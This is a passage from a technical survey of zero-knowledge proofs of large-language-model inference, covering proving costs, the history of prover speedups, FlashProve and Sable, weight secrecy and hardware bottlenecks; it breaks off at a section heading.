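The predicted times get closer to the measured ones as the proof gets larger, because the many short steps that leave the GPU idle matter less. For the longest text, most of the remaining gap is in the sumcheck for softmax. The predicted time covers only the multiplications there, but additions, each followed by a correction to keep the result below p, make up about half of the GPU's instructions.

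Commitments account for only part of the finished prover's measured time. For 4,096 tokens, Sable spends about 0.26 seconds per layer running the integer model and committing to the trace, 1.01 seconds on the sumchecks and lookups, and 0.30 seconds on the final openings, which require encoding the trace again. Over 64 layers, the commitment phase takes about 17 seconds, close to the model's estimate for commitments. The sumcheck and lookup phase, which also includes some work on openings, takes nearly two thirds of the total time.

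Other provers divide their time differently. Xia and colleagues added timers to several of them and found that no single cost was always the largest. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (36 percent) for 1,024 tokens, but computing the trace took 44 percent for 2,048 tokens. On a single transformer block, the Expander prover spent 80 to 85 percent of its time on sumchecks and at most 5.5 percent on commitments and openings. ZKTorch, which relies on a different kind of proof, spent 56 percent of its time on commitments when proving part of a block. A breakdown for one prover, including Sable's, is therefore a poor guide to where another could save time.

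### Width, length and experts

Sable has to handle three groups of numbers, which grow at different rates. The table gives their counts, in billions, for Qwen2.5-32B. The count of softmax outputs follows from the model's 64 layers and 40 heads and from how Sable arranges the scores in blocks.

| Committed numbers (billions) | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, encoded once but opened in every proof | 34 | 34 | Parameters |
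| Softmax outputs | 22 | 346 | Heads × layers × tokens² |
| Rest of the trace | 61 | 257 | Width × layers × tokens |

**Width.** Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic per token but only doubles the intermediate values. If the size of each head stays the same, the numbers of heads and attention scores also double. The trace therefore grows more slowly than the arithmetic, and the overhead falls as models get wider. In *zkLLMPoT*, going from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, a factor of 104, raised the proving time from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, a factor of 8.3. The similar pattern in zkLLM's times is therefore due to the structure of the model as well as the efficiency of the GPU.

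The one-time commitment to the weights doesn't get the same saving. At the rate given in *zkLLMPoT*, it takes about half an hour for 13 billion parameters, 12 to 14 times as long as a proof. Each proof also has to open the weights, which sets a minimum proving time for short texts. Xia and colleagues measured this step in VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), using a model with 7 billion parameters. Opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

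As the input gets longer, more of the prover's time goes to attention scores, which need a lot of proving work for the little arithmetic they involve. In Qwen2.5-32B, computing a score and using it in the weighted average takes about 512 operations, and for each score the prover has to commit to one softmax output and make one lookup. Each output of a weight-matrix multiplication, by comparison, usually takes 10,240 operations or more. Beyond about 12,000 tokens, the softmax outputs make up more than half of the trace.

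This is why Sable takes 57 percent longer to prove one text of 16,384 tokens than four of 4,096. The long text needs only about 12 percent more arithmetic for inference, but the prover must commit to 88 percent more numbers. Long texts therefore have a higher proving overhead relative to well-optimized inference. But Sable's overhead relative to its own integer engine falls slightly, from 45 to 41, because the engine's running time grows by a larger factor than the proving time, from 5.60 to 9.60 seconds.

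The difference would be larger for much longer texts. By the same count, a text of 131,072 tokens would need, per token, about nine times as many committed numbers as one of 4,096, but only a little over twice as much arithmetic. These figures are extrapolated, since Sable's GPU runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model saves less work in proving than in inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token, about a tenth as many as the dense model Qwen3-32B. For 4,096 tokens, its proof needs a third as many lookups as the dense model's and takes 84.7 seconds instead of 121.8, about 30 percent less time.

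Solberg attributes this partly to attention and to the commitment, which still covers all 30.5 billion weights. The prover also has to show, for every token and layer, that the 8 experts the model chose had the highest scores out of 128. This model's layers are also narrow. A number inside one of its experts comes from a sum of 2,048 products, compared with 5,120 in the dense model, so each number the prover commits to covers less arithmetic.

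Proving more tokens at once spreads the work of proving the weights over more tokens. Proving four texts takes 2.15 times as long as proving one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, compared with 2.74 times for the dense Qwen2.5-32B, because the weights account for more of the work in the mixture of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, proving time falls from 6.27 to 3.36 picoseconds per active parameter per token. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds on Llama 4 Maverick with 24 texts in a batch, so a mixture of experts can need as little proving time per active parameter as the dense models in Sable.

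## How fast did the cost of proving inference fall up to mid-2026?

Proving one token of GPT-2 probably became 300 to 400 times faster between 2023 and 2026. The usual figure is 9,000 times, based on a drop from about an hour to 0.40 seconds, but the hour was the time for a proof that seems to have covered a few dozen tokens. Most of the improvement came from better proof methods. Progress was less steady for models with billions of parameters, and a GPU prover from 2024 had a lower proving rate than most of its successors up to mid-2026.

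### Before 2025: circuits and an early GPU prover

ZKML and zkLLM are no longer current, but researchers still use both as baselines. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns a neural network into a circuit for halo2, a general-purpose proof system. The circuit is a large grid of numbers. Equations link the numbers within a row, other constraints force two cells to be equal, and lookups check cells against a table.

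The same operation can fit into this grid in several ways. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the circuit can either split a b-bit number into its bits, which takes b + 2 cells, or look up the answer, which takes two cells and a table with 2ᵇ rows. The table is worthwhile only if the model uses the function often. ZKML therefore estimates the proving time of many complete layouts and picks the fastest. For a distilled (smaller) version of GPT-2, this reduced proving time from 5,952 to 3,652 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processor cores and 1 TB of memory.

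The chosen grid had 2²⁵ rows and 13 columns, or more than 400 million cells. The halo2 prover has to run Fourier transforms and elliptic-curve calculations on these columns, using very large numbers. The number of rows must be a power of two, so going one row over a power of two nearly doubles the work.

In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report that ZKML took 3,601 seconds to produce a GPT-2 proof on their own machine, and they also give a figure of 159 seconds per token for ZKML. These figures don't match the hour per token that people often quote. If both describe the same kind of run, the proof covered about 23 tokens.

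In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang replaced the general circuit with sumchecks, which can prove matrix products with little computation, and wrote the prover for a GPU. They also designed two protocols for operations that sumcheck doesn't handle directly. The first, tlookup, is a lookup based on sums of fractions. A GPU can compute all the fractions at once, whereas many earlier lookup protocols had to process their entries one after another. Sumchecks then prove that the fractions are correct and have the right total.

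The second protocol, zkAttn, avoids proving the division in softmax. For each row of scores z₁, …, zₙ, the prover chooses a number c so that the values exp(zᵢ − c) are the softmax shares. For example, if the exponentials of two scores are 1 and 3, subtracting c = ln 4 from both scores before exponentiating gives the shares 1/4 and 3/4. Proving that c is the correct logarithm would be difficult, so the prover shows that the shares add up to 1, within a small tolerance. As *zkLLMPoT* later did, zkAttn looks up the exponential digit by digit. It uses five tables of 65,536 rows each.

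Sun, Li and Zhang found zkLLM about 50 times faster than the earlier circuit-based software on the same hardware. That software ran out of memory above 1.5 billion parameters, so they estimated its times for larger models. They credit both the new protocols and the GPU code for the speedup, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Anchuri and colleagues report a zkLLM time of 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 620 seconds in the original paper.

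### 2025: general compilers and a faster CPU prover

ZKTorch was an attempt to keep the generality of a compiler without one huge circuit. It breaks a model into small standard operations, each with its own protocol, and supports 61 types of layer. This produces many small proofs, so ZKTorch merges them by folding, which combines two claims of the same form into one by adding them with random weights. The folding method it builds on had to add proofs one at a time, whereas ZKTorch can merge many pairs in parallel. The compiler also simplifies the model first, for example by computing GELU, an activation function, with one lookup instead of six.

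On the same machine, ZKTorch proved GPT-2 in 599 seconds, six times faster than ZKML. It also proved Llama-2-7B on a single input token in 2,646 seconds, using a server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory. Karvonen and colleagues therefore correctly report 2,646 seconds per token. But ZKTorch proved GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on two tokens in 1,398 seconds, about half the time it took to prove the slightly larger Llama-2-7B on one.

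Another compiler from 2025, zkPyTorch, reportedly takes 150 seconds per token to prove inference for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. That is far less time than ZKTorch needs for a model of similar size, and on much less hardware. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because a time per token doesn't show how many tokens each proof covered.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on one type of model and proved GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. It uses sumchecks and lookups, as zkLLM does, but reduces the work in several ways.

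Earlier circuits imitated divisions and square roots with up to thousands of additions and multiplications. In zkGPT, the prover supplies the result and proves it correct with only a range check, like the one Sable uses for rounding.

**Matrix products.** Sumcheck needs matrix dimensions that are powers of two, so a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights has to be padded to 1,024 × 4,096, which makes 44 percent of its entries zeros. zkGPT skips these zeros. It also saves multiplications by computing the products for small numbers in advance. On one thread, this reduced the time for all of GPT-2's weight matrices from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds.

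**Rounding.** When the model rounds twice in a row, zkGPT often replaces the two roundings with one. This reduced lookup time from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds.

The prover commits to the rounded values in advance, so it can prove many layers of the model in parallel. This shortened one group of sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 185 times faster than ZKML and 279 times faster than a system by Hao and colleagues. The first comparison is more reliable, because Qu and colleagues ran ZKML themselves with the same number of threads. For the second, they added up times from Hao and colleagues' paper, whose software wasn't public.

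### 2026: from the token to the transcript

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole transcript in a single pass, instead of making a separate proof for each new token that covers all the text so far. It is designed for AI agents, which alternate between writing text and using tools such as a web search, so a transcript contains the prompt, everything the model wrote, and the tools' results.

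A single pass is enough because of the causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that models need this mask in training because the later tokens don't exist yet when the model writes. It makes the transcript proof work as follows:

1. In each layer, the model computes an attention score for every pair of positions i and j. It then adds the mask, which is 0 if j is at or before i and −∞ if j comes after i.
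2. Softmax turns the scores for position i into shares. Because exp(−∞) = 0, later tokens get a share of zero. Suppose the exponentials of the scores at position 2 of a three-token text are 1, 3 and 4. Without the mask, the shares would be 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. With the mask they are 1/4, 3/4 and 0, exactly as if the text ended after the second token.
3. The other operations in a layer handle each position separately. The numbers at position i therefore depend only on tokens 1 to i after the first layer, and this remains true after every later layer.
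4. The final scores at position i are thus the same ones that the model used to choose token i + 1. The prover proves this one pass and then checks each token the model wrote against the scores at the previous position.

The prompt and the tools' answers don't need the last check, because the model didn't write them. zkAgent links each tool's answer to a separate proof, which can be a zkVM proof that a program ran correctly or a zkTLS proof of what a server sent over an encrypted connection.

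For example, suppose an agent receives a prompt of 100 tokens, writes a search request of 20 tokens, gets back 50 tokens and writes an answer of 30. Separate proofs for the model's 50 tokens would process between 100 and 199 tokens per proof, or 7,725 in total. The transcript proof processes 200 tokens once, about 39 times fewer.

The mask alone doesn't guarantee identical results in an integer model. If the rounding scale depended on the largest value computed across the whole text, a later token could change the rounding at an earlier position. In zkAgent, the scales depend only on the weights, not the input. Wang and colleagues designed them so that an honest prover can complete the proof for any text.

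For GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds for the whole proof. Wang and colleagues report that this is 767 times faster than zkGPT. At that ratio, zkGPT would take about 307 seconds per token, much more than the 21.8 seconds that Qu and colleagues measured for a proof, presumably because the texts were longer. If the baseline consists of 512 separate zkGPT proofs, then making one proof instead of 512 accounts for a factor of 512 in the speedup, and one zkAgent proof would be only about 1.5 times faster than an average zkGPT proof in this test.

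Verification time falls even more, from 4,361 seconds to 0.42, and this reduction again includes the factor of 512. In a test with a real coding assistant, zkAgent took 99.7 seconds to prove the entire run and 0.28 seconds to verify it.

DeepProve, also from 2026, likewise proves that a finished output is correct instead of repeating the generation inside the proof. Gailly and colleagues explain that repeating it would require either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally intensive simulation of the computer's memory. On one machine, DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (0.34 seconds per token) and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open model (0.70 seconds per token).

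DeepProve appears to be about twice as fast as zkGPT per token position. zkGPT's proof takes 21.8 seconds, and the matrices in Qu and colleagues' tests have 32 rows, which suggests that the proof covers 32 positions, at 0.68 seconds each. Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art, and zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Counting the full 21.8 seconds as the time for one token would make DeepProve 63 times faster.

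In May 2026, researchers presented a prover that takes 1.5 seconds per GPT-2 token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. It proves many kinds of matrix operation with a single type of constraint, and it uses the regular structure of the exponential function so that proving time grows more slowly than the size of the lookup table. It also batches work and computes proofs in parallel. The stated improvement is 2,400-fold, but it would be about 106-fold if ZKML took 159 seconds per token.

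### Better arguments, more tokens or faster machines?

The table lists the main results up to mid-2026. The rates for GPT-2 assume 117 million parameters, and a dash means no comparable value exists. The table omits *NanoZK* because its time for a layer of GPT-2's size is a projection.

| Year | System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per proof | Time | Proving rate (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
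| 2024 | ZKML | Distilled GPT-2 | 128 virtual cores | Perhaps 23 | 3,652 s | — |
| 2024 | zkLLM | OPT-125M | A100 GPU | 2,048 | 73.9 s | 289 |
| 2024 | zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 |
| 2025 | zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 1 core | — | 150 s per token | 19,000 |
| 2025 | ZKTorch | GPT-J, 6B | 64 threads | 2 | 1,398 s | 116,000 |
| 2025 | ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | 64 threads | 1 | 2,646 s | 378,000 |
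| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 | 16 cores | Probably 32 | 21.8 s | 5,800 |
| 2026 | zkAgent | GPT-2 | — | 512 | 205 s | 3,400 |
| 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2 | One machine | — | 0.34 s per token | 2,900 |
| 2026 | DeepProve | Gemma 3 | One machine | — | 0.70 s per token | — |
| 2026 | Prover presented in May | GPT-2 | — | — | 1.5 s per token | 13,000 |

The clearest evidence about better proof methods comes from zkGPT. With 32 threads, ZKML took 4,026 seconds, zkGPT without its optimizations took 52.3, and the finished zkGPT took 21.8. Replacing the general circuit with sumchecks and efficient lookups therefore made proofs about 77 times faster, and the optimizations added a factor of 2.4. Together they give the factor of 185, as long as both systems proved texts of the same length. GPT-2 lost little accuracy when Qu and colleagues converted it to integers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model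 predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on a standard dataset.

If ZKML's proof covered the same 32 tokens, it took about 126 seconds per token, 315 times as long as zkAgent's 0.40 seconds. On that assumption, zkGPT was 185 times faster than ZKML, and zkAgent was 1.7 times faster than zkGPT. The 1.7-fold gain could come from better cryptographic arguments, longer texts or different hardware, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. The rest of the apparent 9,000-fold fall, a factor of nearly 30, comes from counting ZKML's whole proof as one token.

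Proving more tokens at once can also reduce the work per token, especially on a GPU. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 and measured a proving time of 15.8 seconds, probably for 32 tokens. Sun, Li and Zhang measured 73.9 seconds for 2,048 tokens on OPT-125M, a model of about the same size, using the same type of GPU. The second proof took less than five times as long for probably 64 times as many tokens, so the time per token fell by a factor of about 14. The much larger factor of 512 for zkAgent is a saving only for a provider who would otherwise make a new proof for every token.

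The contribution of hardware is harder to determine. Using 32 threads instead of one made the unoptimized zkGPT 6.1 times faster. In the GPT-2 comparison, zkLLM on an A100 was only 1.4 times faster than zkGPT on a 16-core processor. Because the GPU's peak speed is 30 times higher, Qu and colleagues conclude that zkGPT would probably be faster on equal hardware. They may be right, but the GPU reaches that peak only in its matrix-multiplication units, which provers can hardly use. A text of 32 tokens is also too short to use a large GPU fully.

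Long texts and a GPU explain much of zkLLM's low proving rate. zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token to prove a model with 13 billion parameters, about the same as zkAgent needed two years later for a model 100 times smaller. However, zkAgent also proves how the model chose each token and where the tools' answers came from, which zkLLM does not. None of the later systems in the table has a lower rate than zkLLM's 30 picoseconds, although Solberg brought the rate down to 0.69 picoseconds with Sable in late 2026.

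## Can inference of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters be proved today?

Inference of a model this large can be proved today for short texts. Anthropic's FlashProve proves inference of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, on a single GPU for texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Solberg's Sable proves inference of smaller models, with about 30 billion parameters, but it handles texts 16 times as long and covers the complete reply.

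### A 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that length, which is roughly 900 times faster, though different hardware may account for part of the gap.

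The GPU time per request falls further when FlashProve proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speed of one H100 for three batch sizes, and the times in the table follow from these speeds.

| Requests of 1,024 tokens in a batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
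| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

Batches of 64 don't run reliably on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so the usual figure of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24.

Going from one request to 24 adds 162 seconds, or about 7 seconds for each extra request. A batch therefore seems to take a fixed time of about 52 seconds, plus about 7 seconds per request. On this estimate, 64 requests would take 503 seconds, close to the actual 531.

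Each extra request adds little proving work because each token uses only a small part of the model. Maverick's mixture layers have 128 experts each, and a token passes through one of them and a part that all tokens share. The other 127 experts compute nothing for that token, so they add no intermediate values to the trace for the prover to commit to or look up.

Most of the fixed overhead probably comes from the weights. The 1,024 tokens of one request are spread over the 128 experts in a layer, about 8 tokens per expert on average, so even a single request uses nearly all of the model's weights. In a batch of 24 requests, each expert processes about 192 tokens, so the work of fetching and mixing its weights is divided among more tokens.

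FlashProve can form such batches because the replies already exist when it starts. At 4 bits each, Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB, two and a half times the GPU's memory. The prover therefore keeps them in the host machine's memory and sends them to the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time.

Batching makes clients wait longer for their proofs. A batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes, compared with one minute for a single request. The delay hardly matters to an auditor who checks replies days later, but in many uses it rules out checking a reply before acting on it.

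FlashProve's overhead ranges from 72 to 94, depending on how busy the ordinary server is. Pogorelec reports that the figure of 94 is for the heaviest load in Anthropic's tests.

### Keeping the weights secret

Sable reveals the weights after about 19,000 proofs because of how it encodes them. Like FlashProve, it uses a Reed–Solomon code, which treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at more points than there are coefficients. If the only weights are 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5X, and the code stores its values at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. Anyone who sees two of these values can work out both weights.

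Sable's columns hold up to 2²³ weights, and the code turns such a column into 2²⁴ values in 2²² groups of four. Each proof opens 153 random groups in every column so that the verifier can check the encoding. After T proofs, a client who keeps them all has seen an expected fraction of 1 − exp(−153T / 2²²) of the column, and half is enough to reconstruct it. This gives

T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000 proofs.

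At 92.5 seconds per proof, one GPU would give away the whole model in about 20 days.

A hiding commitment prevents this by adding random terms. If the polynomial is 3 + 5X + rX², where r is random and secret, one opened value reveals nothing about the weights 3 and 5, because any other pair of weights would give the same value for some r. Two opened values do reveal something, because the client can combine them to eliminate r and get an equation in the weights alone. A fixed number of random terms can therefore protect only a fixed number of proofs.

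Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches per commitment. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly 16 million. A provider who proved every request separately would reach the limit after 688,127 requests. With full batches, one GPU would take almost five years to use up the commitment, while 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days. The provider would then need another 39 minutes to produce a new commitment, and clients would have to download 6.5 MB to get it.

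Zero knowledge is hard to test because a proof that leaks secret information can look exactly like one that doesn't. Anthropic's team therefore used Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove the protocol's soundness, zero knowledge and completeness (an honest prover can always produce a valid proof). According to Constantin, the team also used Lean because Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and people find Claude's design choices hard to audit.

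The Lean proofs cover the protocol and the slower of FlashProve's two verifiers, which is written in Lean. The team proved that this verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The proofs don't cover the fast verifier, written in C++, but the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

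The team did not formally verify the prover. A bug in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, because soundness holds against any prover, even a malicious one. But a bug could reveal the weights, for example by reusing random numbers, so the provider bears most of the risk from the unverified prover.

### How much of a reply the proof covers

The two systems differ in what a client learns from a valid proof.

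| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion active | 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens whose choice a proof checks | One by default | Every token of the reply |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked |
| Reply cut short | Passes as a shorter reply | Fails |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request | 106–477 MiB |
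| Time to verify | 17–21 s | 19–56 s |
| Security proof of the protocol | Checked in Lean | On paper |

By default, FlashProve checks only that one token had the highest score, which is weak evidence about the rest of the reply. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model that picks the same token as the committed model 70 percent of the time. A proof for one token would miss the substitution 70 percent of the time. If the client picked ten tokens at random and the provider had to prove each one, that figure would fall to about 3 percent, assuming the positions are independent. The ten proofs would take about 92 seconds of GPU time in full batches.

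The default test also doesn't suit ordinary chat services, which usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A correct reply then contains many tokens that didn't have the highest score. FlashProve's optional setting accepts such tokens, but it doesn't show that the server drew them fairly.

Sable proves the sampling of each token. The client sends a random number, and the seed is a hash of this number, the commitment to the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. At each position, the integer model turns the scores into whole-number weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. It then multiplies the sum of these weights by a fraction derived from the seed, rounds down, and picks the token whose range contains the result. With three tokens of weights 5, 3 and 2, the ranges are 0–4, 5–7 and 8–9. A fraction of 0.64 gives 6.4, which rounds down to 6,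 so the server has to output the second token.

This check takes little extra work. For a reply of 16 tokens, random sampling added 304 lookups to about 108 billion and 0.08 MiB to the proof, and Solberg found no measurable difference in proving time. The extra work should remain relatively small for longer replies. For a reply of 4,000 tokens, the scores for Qwen2.5-32B's whole vocabulary would be about 600 million numbers, less than 1 percent of the trace for a text of 4,096 tokens.

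Sable's guarantee has conditions, though. The client must see the entire text that the model read, including any system prompt (the provider's own instructions at the start of a conversation), which many companies keep secret. The client must also get the integer model's tables and other constants from a source other than the server, because a server that chose its own tables could change what the model computes. The server can also refuse to answer. With random sampling, it could keep refusing until the client's number produced a reply the provider wanted, so clients would have to count refusals.

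### Sable's proof sizes and memory

Solberg measured what Sable needs to prove three amounts of text with Qwen2.5-32B.

| Text | Proving time | GPU memory | Host memory | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 36.8 GiB | 101 GiB | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| 4 × 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 63.5 GiB | 155 GiB | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| 1 × 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 71.8 GiB | 175 GiB | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

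The proof's size comes mainly from how the verifier checks the commitment. For the shortest text, Sable arranges the committed numbers in 32,600 columns, and the proof must open 153 groups of four numbers in each column. At 4 bytes per number, the opened numbers take up about 76 MiB, more than half of the proof. Most of the rest is Merkle paths and sumcheck messages.

An earlier version of Sable had 84,800 columns and produced proofs of 360 MiB. Solberg shrank the proofs by packing the numbers into fewer, longer columns and letting many columns share the same Merkle paths. The packing increased the count of committed numbers by only 2.5 percent. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs further with recursion, sending the client a short proof that the large one is valid. The recursion and zero knowledge are both unfinished.

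Whoever verifies one of Sable's batches needs all of its prompts and replies, so a provider can't combine requests from different clients without showing them each other's text. Batching therefore helps only a client with several long requests or an auditor who is allowed to read everything. GPU memory also limits batch size. A proof for eight texts of 4,096 tokens did not fit into the 96 GB of Solberg's GPU.

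### The proved model and the served model

The integer models that FlashProve and Sable prove don't always predict the same next token as the originals. FlashProve's model comes from a 4-bit release of Maverick's weights. Solberg reports that its most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 percent, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher than the original's. The original models and the texts differ, so these numbers don't show which conversion method is better.

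Despite these disagreements, the integer versions of Sable's two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the 16-bit originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Many tokens presumably changed where two words were almost equally likely and either would do. Anthropic ran no such tests on FlashProve's integer version of Maverick, so nobody knows how well it keeps the original's abilities.

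Solberg recovered some of the lost accuracy without adding proving time. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which Sable stores as lists of 8-bit numbers. Solberg let each group of attention heads divide the scale differently between the query and the key, so that neither wastes its limited range. This removed 53 percent of the excess perplexity for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 percent for Qwen3-32B.

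Even if the integer model is good enough, a provider can't keep serving the floating-point model and attach proofs from the integer one, because a single different token changes everything generated after it. If the two models' tokens differed independently at 6.8 percent of positions, half of all replies would differ within the first ten tokens. The actual rate is probably lower, because a model's own text is more predictable to it than the test texts, but long replies would still often differ. The provider therefore has to serve the integer model. With Solberg's software, processing a 4,096-token text and generating a short reply takes about 1.75 times as long with the integer model as with the FP8 model.

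Song considers this mismatch a security problem as well as an inconvenience. A provider who serves the floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply. Whether it can depends on hidden values inside the model, so clients can learn about the model from the failures. Suppose a client wants to find out which of two models a provider uses, and knows prompts for which proofs fail 1 percent of the time with the first model and never with the second. If the provider proves 300 replies to these prompts without a failure, the first model is unlikely, because it would produce such a run only about 5 percent of the time.

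The objection is weaker against a provider who serves the integer model, since the reply and the proof then come from the same function. It still applies in part, because Sable's integer model is undefined when an intermediate value grows too large, and the prover then has to stop. With public weights, this failure reveals nothing new, because clients can run the model themselves and confirm it, but in a version that hid the weights, it would reveal something about them.

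Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, leaves the floating-point server unchanged. It records the inputs and outputs of individual operations and proves that randomly chosen ones are correct within the rounding error the hardware allows. Each check starts from the values the server computed, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, this method rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results. But Song's main measurement of a full proof, which took 450 seconds of GPU time, is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Researchers have proved inference of models with hundreds of billions of parameters only in an integer version.

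### Frontier models and long texts

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so only open models can be compared directly. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. It has about two and a half times as many total parameters as Maverick and about twice as many active ones. At FlashProve's rate of 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, one H100 would prove about 56 tokens per second for a model of this size. The weights would take up about 500 GB at 4 bits each, and the fixed overhead of each batch would probably grow with them.

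Nobody has published such a measurement, and a different architecture could change the result, but size alone no longer looks like the main obstacle. A model with ten times as many parameters as Maverick would need about 2 TB for its weights, and ZKTorch used a server with 4 TB of memory in 2025.

The length of the text is a harder problem, because coding assistants and other agents often work with 100,000 tokens or more, about a hundred times FlashProve's limit. A provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a long conversation into windows of 1,024 tokens, because the model would then process each window separately and compute different scores. FlashProve's speed on short texts also doesn't reliably predict its speed on long ones, where attention accounts for most of the computation.

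Solberg's measurements allow a rough estimate for Qwen2.5-32B. One text of 16,384 tokens has four times as many attention scores as four texts of 4,096, and proving it takes 144 seconds longer. The scores therefore account for about 193 of the 398 seconds, and everything else takes about 205. In a text of 131,072 tokens, which is eight times as long, the time for the scores would grow by a factor of 64 and the rest by about 8:

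64 × 193 s + 8 × 205 s ≈ 14,000 s

That is nearly four hours on one GPU, or about 4.4 times as long per token as for 16,384 tokens.

Such a proof would also need far more memory than Solberg's GPU has. Sable handles the model one layer at a time, so each layer has to fit in memory. A single layer would produce 64 times as many softmax outputs as it does for a text of 16,384 tokens, which is as many as all 64 layers produce together for the shorter text. The prover would have to divide each layer into smaller pieces. The integer model would not need to change, because Solberg designed its attention arithmetic for texts of up to about a million tokens.

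## How much do GPUs and special-purpose chips help?

GPUs help a great deal, and the fastest proofs of large language models all run on them. Some designs for special-purpose chips are tens of times faster than GPU provers, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on small general-purpose proofs. Special-purpose chips would still have to fetch data from memory, so memory speed could limit them, as it already limits parts of Sable.

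### The operations that take the most time

Wang, Dong and Gao, in *GenZA*, measured three general-purpose provers on an 80-thread server, using a test circuit with about a million gates.

| Prover | Largest share of proving time | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Multi-scalar multiplication, 70% | Number-theoretic transform, 29% |
| HyperPlonk | Multi-scalar multiplication, 59% | Sumcheck, 33% |
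| Plonky2 | Merkle trees, 69% | Other polynomial arithmetic, 14% |

**Multi-scalar multiplication** produces elliptic-curve commitments by multiplying each number by its own fixed point on the curve and adding the results. According to Computer Architecture Today, adding two points takes 16 or more multiplications of numbers that are usually about 256 bits long. Provers save additions by grouping points that have the same multiplier, as in 3P + 5Q + 3R = 3(P + R) + 5Q. They split long multipliers into short pieces so that more of them match. Most of the additions don't depend on each other, so a GPU can do many at once.

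**The number-theoretic transform** is the fast Fourier transform for finite fields. It converts the N coefficients of a polynomial into its values at N points, in about N log N steps instead of N². Sable uses it for Reed–Solomon encoding. Each stage does little arithmetic but combines numbers stored far apart in memory.

Building a Merkle tree requires about one hash for each leaf and one for each pair of fingerprints combined above the leaves. Hashing takes a lot of computation for each number fetched from memory.

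In sumcheck, the prover does only a few multiplications for each list entry, but it can't start a round until it has the random challenge from the previous one.

Speeding up only one of these operations has a limited effect. If multi-scalar multiplication took no time at all, the Groth16 prover in the table would be only 3.3 times faster. *Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) made another prover's sumchecks about 8 times faster on a GPU, but the whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster because the commitments then took most of the time.

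### Why small numbers suit GPUs

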